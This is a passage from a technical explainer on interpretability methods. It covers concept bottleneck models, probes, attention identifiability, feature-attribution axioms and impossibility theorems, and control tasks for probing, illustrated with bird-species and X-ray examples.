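where the sum covers all the concepts and λ sets the weight on the concept loss. With λ = 1, the example bird adds 2.12 for its concepts and 0.97 for its species, so training has more to gain from better concepts. With λ = 0.01, the concepts add only 0.02. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concept names at all, while a very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

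Joint training can improve the final prediction by changing what the concept values represent, which is one source of leakage. For example, it might raise the "striped chest" value for every bird that resembles species A, with or without visible stripes.

### Accuracy on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on CUB, a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The original labels were noisy because non-experts had supplied them. For example, some called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. The researchers therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same labels. They kept the 112 concepts present in at least ten species.

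They also used 36,369 knee X-rays, which radiologists had graded for arthritis. The model predicted a grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

In the table, bird errors are the percentage of wrong answers. X-ray errors are root mean square errors, a typical distance from the right value. They are measured in grades for the final prediction and in standard deviations for the concepts. The ordinary network does not predict concepts, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

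| Model | Species error | Bird concept error | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, independent and sequential training raised the species error by more than six percentage points, while joint training raised it by 2.4.

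Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds, so these results do not show the full effect of λ. Across the values they tried, they found little trade-off between task and concept accuracy on X-rays. They found some on birds, where joint models with a very low λ identified species more accurately but predicted the concepts less accurately.

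Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to predict the concepts as a side task, without using them to predict the species. Its species error was 16.2 per cent, lower than that of any model in the table. Learning the concepts evidently helped, and the bottleneck models lost accuracy because they had to predict the species from the concepts alone. However, correcting a concept in the side-task network would not change the species it predicts.

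A bottleneck can also make a model less dependent on an image's background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7 per cent of test images, and the joint model in 48.2 per cent. Species with different backgrounds share concepts such as a black wing, so the background is a less useful clue to a concept than to a species. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts chosen and on how the test data differ from the training data.

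### The values passed between the two parts

The sequential and joint bird models pass concept logits, rather than probabilities, to the label predictor. This complicates corrections, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile value from the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile value for "absent". A joint model that passed probabilities was easier to correct, but its species error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

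*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes soft concepts, which are logits or probabilities, from hard ones, which are either 0 or 1. A hard model draws many sets of zeros and ones from the concept probabilities, so a concept with probability 0.2 is 1 in about 20% of the sets. It makes a prediction from each set and averages the results. For the example bird, the average probability of species A would be about 0.39, close to the soft model's 0.38. Researchers introduced hard concepts to reduce leakage, because a single 0 or 1 can carry less extra information than a decimal.

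In most of these models, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even when they are related. Hoffmann and colleagues add a module that estimates how the concept logits vary together, so that a correction to one also adjusts the others. Suppose the logit for stripes has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with the logit for warm colour. Raising the stripes logit by 4 then lowers the expected colour logit by 2. Training this module for an existing CUB model took about 12 minutes, while training a similar model from scratch took over two hours. The module raised species accuracy from 67.4 to 68.4 per cent. Koh and colleagues' joint model reached about 80 per cent on CUB, so accuracies from different papers are hard to compare.

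### Concept completeness

A bottleneck can be accurate only if its concepts contain the information needed for the task. If two species differ only in the shape of their beaks and no concept describes beaks, even perfect concept values will not separate them. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the requirement as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The formula means that once the true concepts C are known, the input X reveals almost nothing more about the answer Y. This concept completeness is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients, which means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline.

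Counting the possible combinations sometimes shows that a set of concepts is incomplete. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a test built from celebrity photographs, with six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes. Six such concepts have only 64 combinations, too few to identify every class. At least eight concepts would be necessary, and they would be enough only if every class had its own combination.

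Even a complete set of concepts may be of little use if the label predictor is too simple. For example, no weighted sum of concepts can pick out a species that always has exactly one of two markings. Linear probes miss such patterns for the same reason.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete sets of concepts are normal in practice, because labels are expensive and developers can't foresee every property they will need. On CUB, models trained with fewer concepts were less accurate, and accuracy fell more with independent training than with methods that allow more leakage. Leakage is therefore harder to judge, because the extra information that makes a concept's name less accurate may also make up for a missing concept.

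### Concept embeddings

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced, give each concept more room by using a list of numbers instead of a single value. For every concept, the encoder computes one vector for "present", c⁺, and one for "absent", c⁻. It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present and mixes the two vectors:

ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Suppose that for the bird with p = 0.2 for stripes, c⁺ is (1.0, 0.4) and c⁻ is (−0.6, 0.2). The label predictor receives (−0.28, 0.24). When the user marks the stripes as present, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (1.0, 0.4). During training, the researchers randomly replaced a quarter of the predicted probabilities with the true labels, so that the model would respond well to corrections.

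On the celebrity task, the model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On an artificial task with incomplete concepts, it was up to 45 points more accurate than models with one value per concept.

This design is more accurate, but its explanation is less exact. The encoder recomputes both vectors for each photograph, so the label predictor can receive different numbers for two birds with the same probability of stripes. The user sees only the probabilities, which no longer determine the prediction, and can't calculate the effect of a correction from them.

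The University of Cambridge's lecture course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also covers a probabilistic variant for ambiguous inputs, such as a photograph in which a branch hides the bird's chest. The variant predicts a range of possible vectors for each concept, and the user can tell from a wide range that the concept is uncertain.

### Side channels for missing concepts

Developers can also make up for missing concepts with a side channel, which carries information from the input to the output without passing through the concepts. If a side channel adds 0.8 to the example bird's original logit of −0.5, the logit becomes 0.3 and the probability of species A rises to 0.57. The model now predicts species A even though neither concept value has changed, so the concepts don't explain the new prediction.

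Side channels also make corrections less reliable. Koh and colleagues note that a side channel may contain its own information about a concept, so correcting the named value may leave another version of the same mistake in place. Hybrid bottlenecks, which add unnamed values alongside the concepts, have this problem. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections barely affected the accuracy of these models.

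Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, limit the side channel by training it last. They first fit the label predictor to the concepts and freeze it, then train a residual predictor r on the hidden state h to correct the remaining errors. The output is f(ĉ) + r(h), and users can remove r to see the prediction from the concepts alone. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, the concepts alone gave 52.0 per cent accuracy, and adding the residual raised it to 68.0 per cent. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual mostly changes wrong predictions, but acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

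### Fitting concepts to an existing network

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models can be built without training a new network or labeling concepts in the training data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze an existing network and find a concept activation vector for each concept, as in TCAV. Their experiments used 50 pairs of images per concept, which could come from a different dataset than the training data. They then measure how far each hidden state extends along each vector and train a simple label predictor on these measurements.

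For networks such as CLIP, which place images and text in the same space, a written description can replace the example images. The vector that CLIP computes for the word "stripes" becomes the direction for stripes. Using descriptions raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0 to 60.0 per cent, partly because it allowed more concepts, but the original network reached 70.1 per cent. CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

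A post-hoc model with eight skin concepts came close to the original network on one collection of images. It scored 0.947 and the original scored 0.963, where 1 means perfect separation of harmful and harmless lesions. On a second collection it scored 0.736, substantially below the original's 0.821, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who report both figures, say it matched the original there too.

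Label-free models also automate the choice of concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class. They deleted duplicates, long descriptions and concepts too similar to the class names, since using the concept "sparrow" to explain the prediction "sparrow" would be useless. CLIP then scored how well each remaining concept matched each training image.

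The concept layer multiplies the frozen network's hidden state by a matrix, and training adjusts this matrix until each output rises and falls with CLIP's scores for its concept. Oikarinen and colleagues discarded concepts whose outputs matched CLIP's scores poorly, then trained a label predictor with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, so that people could read it. No human checks the concept labels, so if CLIP's scores for "striped chest" are wrong, the new model will learn the same mistake.

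On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, the label-free model classified 72.0 per cent of images correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for the original network. Part of the loss came from the small number of weights in the model's last layer, because the original network scored 74.4 per cent with a similarly sparse last layer.

Oikarinen and colleagues also report a large advantage over post-hoc models in classifying birds, with 74.3 per cent accuracy against 59.6. But they started from a network that scored 76.7 per cent, while the one Yuksekgonul and colleagues used scored only 61.2. In each paper's own experiments, the method lost about 2.4 percentage points from its starting network, so the difference mainly reflects the accuracy of the starting networks.

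### Between a probe and a bottleneck

Post-hoc and label-free models compute each concept's score as a weighted sum of the values in a frozen network's hidden state, which is in effect a linear probe, as in the sparrow model. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists the weights of trained probes as one possible source of the concept directions.

A new label predictor turns these readings into an answer, so the explanation describes the new model. The original network may have reached its answers in another way. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 70.1 to 52.0 per cent, the two models must disagree on at least 18 per cent of the images. A post-hoc bottleneck is therefore useful to someone willing to replace the original network, but much less useful to an auditor who has to explain a decision the original has already made.

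A frozen network's hidden states also limit how accurately concepts can be read from it. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, probes on the ordinary network made about three times as many concept errors as the bottlenecks. The probes' F1 score, which penalises both missed properties and false detections, was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottlenecks. The ordinary network had learned to separate species, and some concepts were hard to recover from its hidden states.

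The new model's accuracy doesn't show that its concepts match their names. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines this by replacing the concept directions with random ones. Measuring a 512-entry hidden state along 512 random directions will almost certainly preserve all its information, and a label predictor can use that information whatever the directions are called. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model computes 4,505 concepts from the original network's final hidden state, which has only 2,048 entries, so the main restriction on the model is the small number of concepts each class can use.

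Some newer methods look for directions first and name them later. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts them from a trained network, then describes them using a model that handles both images and text. Sinha and Zhang consider concepts learned without labels less trustworthy because nobody controls what they represent.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of values, most of them zero. Each value is an unnamed candidate concept. The method then uses feature attribution to find parts of the input that an ordinary classifier relies on but the bottleneck does not use, and adds a concept that helps to cover them. The final set is small enough for a person to check the automatically generated names, and Stammer and colleagues recommend doing so. They warn that even a correctly named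 concept may reflect an accidental pattern in the data.

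## What can be proved about each method

Some facts about these methods follow from their formulas alone, so they hold for every network that meets the stated conditions. Most of the known proofs show that an explanation cannot support certain conclusions without further evidence.

### Different attention weights, same output

Suppose one attention head in the sparrow transformer draws on three patches, showing the chest, a wing and some grass, with value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an output of (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The first set of weights suggests that the network used only the bird patches, and the second that it used only the grass patch. The prediction is the same in both cases because the rest of the network receives the same output.

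The softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, so a real network can only approximate these two cases. But it can produce the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and both sets also give (0.5, 0.5).

This example works because the grass vector lies exactly midway between the other two. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that no such coincidence is necessary when the input is long enough. If there are n positions and each value vector has d_v entries, the n weights must satisfy d_v equations to produce a given output, and one more to add up to 1. When n is greater than d_v + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, so the weights can change without affecting the output or their sum. Softmax weights are all positive, and they stay positive if the change is small enough. Infinitely many valid sets of weights therefore give the same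 output. With value vectors of two entries, four patches are always enough.

Each value vector in the language model BERT has 64 entries, so the result applies to any input of at least 66 tokens. An image transformer with heads of the same size would have 197 positions for a photograph cut into 196 patches, one for each patch and one for the CLS token. Its attention weights could change in at least 132 independent directions without affecting the output.

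Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that cancels out, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights peak at the marker that separates sentences. This peak vanishes from the effective weights, so it had no influence on the output. However, effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights as proportions.

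*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the proof ignores how a network generates its attention weights from queries and keys. A query with few entries can produce only a limited range of patterns, and the paper finds that whether the weights are unique depends heavily on how many entries the keys have. The network may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative weights that the proof allows.

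Attention weights can still affect the output despite this proof. In the example, moving a weight of 0.2 from the grass to the chest, without a compensating change elsewhere, changes the output from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). But very different attention maps can produce the same output, so a large weight on the chest does not prove that the prediction depended on the chest.

### A perfect probe of an unused number

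Imagine a sparrow classifier whose last hidden state has only two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 for a striped chest and −1 otherwise. The second, h₂, is 1 for a white throat and 0 otherwise. The Savannah logit is

ℓ = 3h₁ + 0h₂

A probe that predicts "white throat" whenever h₂ exceeds 0.5 is always correct. Yet changing h₂ from 1 to 0 does not change the logit, while changing h₁ from 1 to −1 lowers it from 3 to −3. The white throat can therefore be decoded from h₂, but the model does not use it. A better probe would not reveal this, because it depends on the output weights (3 for h₁ and 0 for h₂), which probing does not examine.

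With TCAV, the dot product of the logit's gradient, (3, 0), and the ideal concept vector for a white throat, (0, 1), is correctly 0. But if most of the white-throated birds in the example pictures also have striped chests, the classifier may learn a vector such as (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is then 1.8, and TCAV wrongly attributes the effect of the stripes to the throat.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question whether probes can reveal even what information a network holds. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a property T, such as a word's part of speech, and the hidden states R. According to a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information about T to the data it starts from. Since the network computes R from the sentence S,

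I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

They then assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. In principle, someone could then recover the sentence from the states, so the inequality also holds in reverse and the two quantities must be equal. Under this assumption, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and so do those of an untrained network if they too differ for every sentence. Researchers using a perfect probe would therefore learn about language rather than about the network.

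The assumption is mild for text if we set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. It is less safe for image networks with ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0 and so can give different photographs the same hidden state.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probes can at best measure how easy the information is to extract. BERT's hidden state for a word contains at least as much information about its part of speech as a fixed vector for that word, because the state also identifies the word. Yet in their experiments, the estimates for BERT were slightly lower than those for the fixed vectors in six of eleven languages. They think this happened because the probes had to learn from limited data.

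This affects the choice of probe. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, for estimating information, but acknowledge that a simple probe may reveal how the network organises it. They do not define ease of extraction. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) defines it by the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. An accurate probe shortens the message, but the effort of reaching that accuracy lengthens it. Even this measure does not show that the network uses the information. In the two-number classifier, the throat could hardly be easier to extract, but it has no effect on the output.

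### Axioms for feature attribution

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. Five of the axioms they discuss are enough to exclude most methods:

- **Completeness:** The attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- **Dummy:** A feature that never affects the output gets 0.
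- **Linearity:** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Implementation invariance:** Two networks that always give the same outputs get the same attributions, however their internal workings differ.
- **Symmetry:** Two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

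A theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its users shows that only path methods satisfy the first four. These methods add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. A further, disputed claim is that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, re-examined that claim and rigorously proved that integrated gradients satisfies completeness and symmetry.

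Shapley values also satisfy all five. They average over all paths that switch features one by one from baseline to input. In game theory, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. The two results are compatible because the game-theoretic result treats each feature as either present or absent, whereas integrated gradients also depends on the values in between.

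The game-theoretic result holds only once the model's output has been defined for cases where some features are missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that two common definitions agree only if the features are independent. Suppose that half of all birds have both striped chests and white throats, that the other half have neither, and that a model outputs 1 for stripes and 0 otherwise. For a bird with both markings, filling in missing features independently of the known ones gives the stripes 0.5 and the throat 0. Filling them in with only the combinations that occur in nature gives each marking 0.25, because a white throat implies stripes. The first result describes what the model does, while the second credits the throat, which the model never uses, because it reveals information about the output.

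### Impossibility theorems

Satisfying the axioms does not make an attribution useful for every purpose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know what the model would do if a feature changed. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might ask whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

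A complete method can give the same attribution in two models that respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose each model's only input is income, the baseline is 0, and the applicant's income is 1 in some unit. Model A outputs the income itself. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as income goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at an income of 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any complete method must give income an attribution of 1 in both. Yet earning slightly more would raise model A's output and lower model B's.

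Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any number of features. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear in a limited sense, including integrated gradients and SHAP. The limited linearity condition applies when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, and requires each feature to get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, they construct a model that has both.

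For any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls, the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1. A coin flip, which ignores the model, also achieves a total of 1.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black image or a single distant training example would. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

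The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training may rarely produce, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in simple functions and in trained networks. For functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, they prove that under certain conditions the attribution's sign disagrees with the slope's at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image tests scored individual pixels, so they do not show how well maps of larger regions work.

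*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. In the earlier example of a chest striped on both sides, the Shapley values of 0.5 suggest that covering one side would halve the output, but it would change nothing. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. A score of 1 for the two sides together would correctly predict the effect of covering both.

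Attributions can still answer narrower questions. If the model is linear, all the standard methods recover its behaviour. For very small changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients may not, because they also depend on a distant baseline. The theorem does not apply to occlusion, which is not complete. An occlusion score correctly measures how the output changes when a particular square covers a particular region.

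Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether altering a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. According to their formula, five random trials detect such an effect 92 per cent of the time, with no false positives. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000.

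### Exact contributions in a linear bottleneck

A concept bottleneck with a linear label predictor falls under the exception for linear models. If b is a constant, w_j is the weight of concept j and ĉ_j is its value, then

ℓ = b + Σ w_j ĉ_j

Changing one concept from ĉ_j to a new value c_j′ changes the logit by exactly w_j(c_j′ − ĉ_j), for every input and every size of change. Neural label predictors and concept embeddings lack this guarantee.

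A concept's current contribution is less clear-cut than the effect of changing the concept, because the contribution depends on what a value of zero means. In the earlier two-concept model, a value of 0.2 for stripes with a weight of 2.0 contributes 0.4 to the logit. If the same model is rewritten with values from −1 to 1, the value becomes −0.6, the weight becomes 1.0, and the constant rises by 1.0. The contribution is then −0.6, although every prediction is unchanged. Marking the stripes as fully present adds 1.6 to the logit in both versions.

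This arithmetic does not use the concept's name. If a programmer swapped the labels "striped chest" and "white throat" on the screen, every contribution would still be numerically exact, but both explanations would be wrong. The formula cannot reveal leakage either, because it remains exact when a concept's value mixes stripes with grass. Checking whether the name is right requires evidence from outside the formula, such as labelled photographs.

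The explanation is also exact only from the concepts to the output. Tracing a high rating for stripes back to pixels requires applying an attribution method to the encoder, and the same impossibility theorem applies there.

### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs treat the arithmetic and the names as separate requirements. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions, including their two tests of faithfulness, which they name agreement and validity:

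- **Nativeness:** The quantities in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- **Agreement:** The explanation predicts how far an intervention moves the logit.
- **Validity:** Training covered interventions of that kind.
- **Interpretation:** The human description of each quantity is accurate.
- **Coverage:** The quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

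Madsen and colleagues apply these conditions to probes, gradients, occlusion, SHAP and bottlenecks, but do not assess attention weights. The table extends the comparison to attention and shows what each method guarantees in ordinary use.

| Method | Nativeness | Agreement | Validity | Interpretation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Yes | No, they predict no change in the logit | Not for edited weights | Positions are clear, but their content is mixed | No |
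| Probe | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Depends on the labelled examples | No |
| Gradient | Yes | For very small changes | Not guaranteed | Pixels or words are visible | No |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP | Yes | For the total change from the baseline | Not with an unfamiliar baseline | Pixels or words are visible | Yes, for that total |
| Occlusion | Yes | For the edit tested | Not with an unfamiliar filler | Regions are visible | No |
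| Linear bottleneck without a side channel | Yes | Exact | Depends on the values used in training | Not guaranteed | Complete |

The bottleneck is stronger on agreement and coverage, though a side channel would reduce its coverage. It is weaker on interpretation, where pixel methods require less proof because a user can see which pixels a map highlights.

In a linear bottleneck, the formula gives the correct change in the logit for any concept value, but a value far outside the training range may produce a prediction that makes no sense. To keep edits valid, Madsen and colleagues require users to stay within the values that occurred in training. The percentile values that Koh and colleagues used for corrections meet this requirement for each concept separately, but a correction may still create a combination of concepts that no training bird had.

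The five conditions, like Guide Labs' definition of faithfulness, suit the company's commercial interest in built-in interpretability. They favor guarantees made in advance over success on a particular model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that each post-hoc method "can in principle succeed". For example, a network may be almost linear over the changes that interest a user, and its gradients would then predict the effects of those changes well. The user can check this by making the changes and comparing the results with the predictions. A bottleneck trained on poor labels, meanwhile, may fail the interpretation condition even though its arithmetic is exact.

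### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even a faithful explanation describes only one of many models that training could have produced. Suppose every Savannah sparrow in a collection of photographs has both a striped chest and a white throat, and every Le Conte's sparrow has neither. One network might identify the species by the stripes and another by the throat. Both would classify every photograph correctly, but correct explanations of them would differ. Researchers call such a group of equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

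Madsen and colleagues cite research in which the same feature received a positive attribution in one model and a negative attribution in another, though the models had almost identical accuracy. In another study they cite, advice on how to obtain a different decision worked for one model but failed for an equally good one. How much this matters depends on the purpose. An auditor who has to explain a decision only needs to understand the model that made it. A biologist who wants to know what distinguishes two species can't rely on a single model, even if the explanation of that model is faithful.

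Guide Labs fixes the list of concepts, the way of calculating their contributions and the baseline for missing inputs before training starts. According to Madsen and colleagues, different training runs will still produce different weights, but users will always receive explanations in the same terms. This makes models easier to compare, since explanations from two bottlenecks with the same six concepts can't refer to properties outside that list.

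However, the models can still use the listed concepts differently. In the invented collection, stripes and white throats always occur together, so the following label predictors give the same logits for every bird if the encoder rates both properties correctly:

ℓ = 2 × stripes − 1

ℓ = 2 × throat − 1

ℓ = stripes + throat − 1

For a Savannah sparrow, the stripes contribute 2, 0 or 1 to the logit, depending on the model. If the encoder misses the stripes on a new bird and a user corrects this by marking them as present, the logit rises by 2, 0 or 1 respectively.

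A training rule can make the choice unique. For example, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights selects the third model, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². But the equal weights then result from the penalty and are not evidence about the birds. Photographs of birds with only one of the two markings, labelled by species, would help to choose between the models.

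## Tests of probes and attributions against known answers

Proofs show how explanation methods can fail, but not how often they fail on trained networks. To measure that, researchers need cases where they already know the right explanation, which they usually have to build. For example, they can add a hospital tag to every training X-ray from one group of patients, confirm that the trained network responds to the tag, and check whether an attribution map highlights it. They can also remove what a method is supposed to detect, such as by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned.

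Most of these cases are simpler than real ones, so failure is stronger evidence than success. A method that misses a large tag will probably miss subtler clues too, but one that finds the tag may still miss them.

### Probes trained on random labels

A probe may identify nouns accurately because the hidden states represent grammar, or because the probe itself has memorised which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate these explanations using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word in a collection of sentences had. Then they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so that "pizza" might always be a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each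 word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results in per cent.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
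| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy over the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random labels. The larger probe's accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units removed much of the probe's capacity to memorise random labels and barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help. In a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

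A more complex probe is sometimes the better choice. On the task of finding the word each word depends on grammatically, the simpler probe was 89.0 per cent accurate and a probe with a hidden layer was 92.3 per cent accurate. The second probe learned random links slightly better than real ones, so its selectivity was −0.7. However, probes with hidden layers were still more accurate under some settings chosen for high selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

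They also compared the probes' mistakes. The probe with a large hidden layer often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, which the linear probe did much less often. They suspect that the larger probe detected signs of a plural, such as the final "s", separately from signs of a proper name and then combined them, which the linear probe is less able to do.

The same problem could arise with birds, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels. A probe for striped chests could score well by recognising the species and memorising its label. A control task would give each species a random label for stripes. If a probe learned the random labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones would be poor evidence that the network represents stripes.

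### What selectivity leaves unclear

Accuracy on random labels depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, because the probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state. The linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer, at 26.0 compared with 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their parts of speech without any representation of grammar.

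*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probe, which works through prompts to a language model, scored 74.48 per cent on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap is the probe's selectivity, and it would make this the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other results indicated the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to check the score on real labels further, but it does not establish that the score came from the probe alone.

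In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov replace accuracy with message length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe, using log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits each. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels and use the predictions to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 takes only 0.15 bits, so a property that the probe can learn from a few examples produces a short message.

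Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell below gives the result for real labels, then for random ones.

| Hidden states | Accuracy | Message length in kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

With fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. A word always has the same random label, whereas its real part of speech can change from one sentence to the next. But the message for the real labels was much shorter. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of probe on these vectors. The probe was more accurate on the random labels at eight of those sizes, but the message was shorter for the real labels at all ten.

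Message length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. A probe for parts of speech reached 97.8 per cent accuracy on the trained ELMo network and still reached 95.7 per cent when all the weights above the word vectors were replaced with random ones. The message length rose from 192 kilobits for the trained network to 294 for the randomized one.

The second ELMo layer has higher selectivity, but the first gives a shorter message for the real labels. Which layer is better depends on whether a researcher wants to discount what the probe could memorise. The ratio of the message length for random labels to that for real ones is 5.4 for the first layer and 6.2 for the second, which matches the order by selectivity.

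Both measures remain in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as a baseline for probing. The review treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. That conclusion is justified only if the control task includes the shortcuts available to the probe.

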